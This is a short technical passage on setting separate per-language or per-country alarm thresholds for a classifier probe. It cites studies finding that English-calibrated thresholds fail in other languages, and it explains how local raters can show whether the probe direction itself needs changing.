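The easiest remedy is to keep one direction and choose a separate alarm threshold for each language or country. In two recent studies of multilingual decision models, which sort inputs into fixed categories, thresholds set in English did not transfer to other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) covers 25 models and 13 languages besides English. Accuracy fell in all 13, but confidence fell only about half as much, so too many wrong answers passed the English threshold. The study recommends calibrating on a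 few hundred labeled items per language.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives similar advice. It sets a threshold using 1,000 American English items, tests it in 51 other language varieties, and finds that the threshold can fail even when calibration is good on average.

Kotalawala and Jayatilleke adjusted the thresholds for Sri Lanka alone, which raised accuracy from 0.890 to 0.916. They set aside no labeled data for validation, so some of the gain may not carry over to new questions.

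Separate thresholds correct only for differences in strictness, so they fail in the two-axis example. To check whether strictness is the only difference, a developer can have local raters judge a few hundred texts, then examine where the probe disagrees with them. If the probe ranks the texts as the raters do, a new threshold is enough. If it ranks mild insults above breaches of rank that the raters consider worse, the direction itself has to change.
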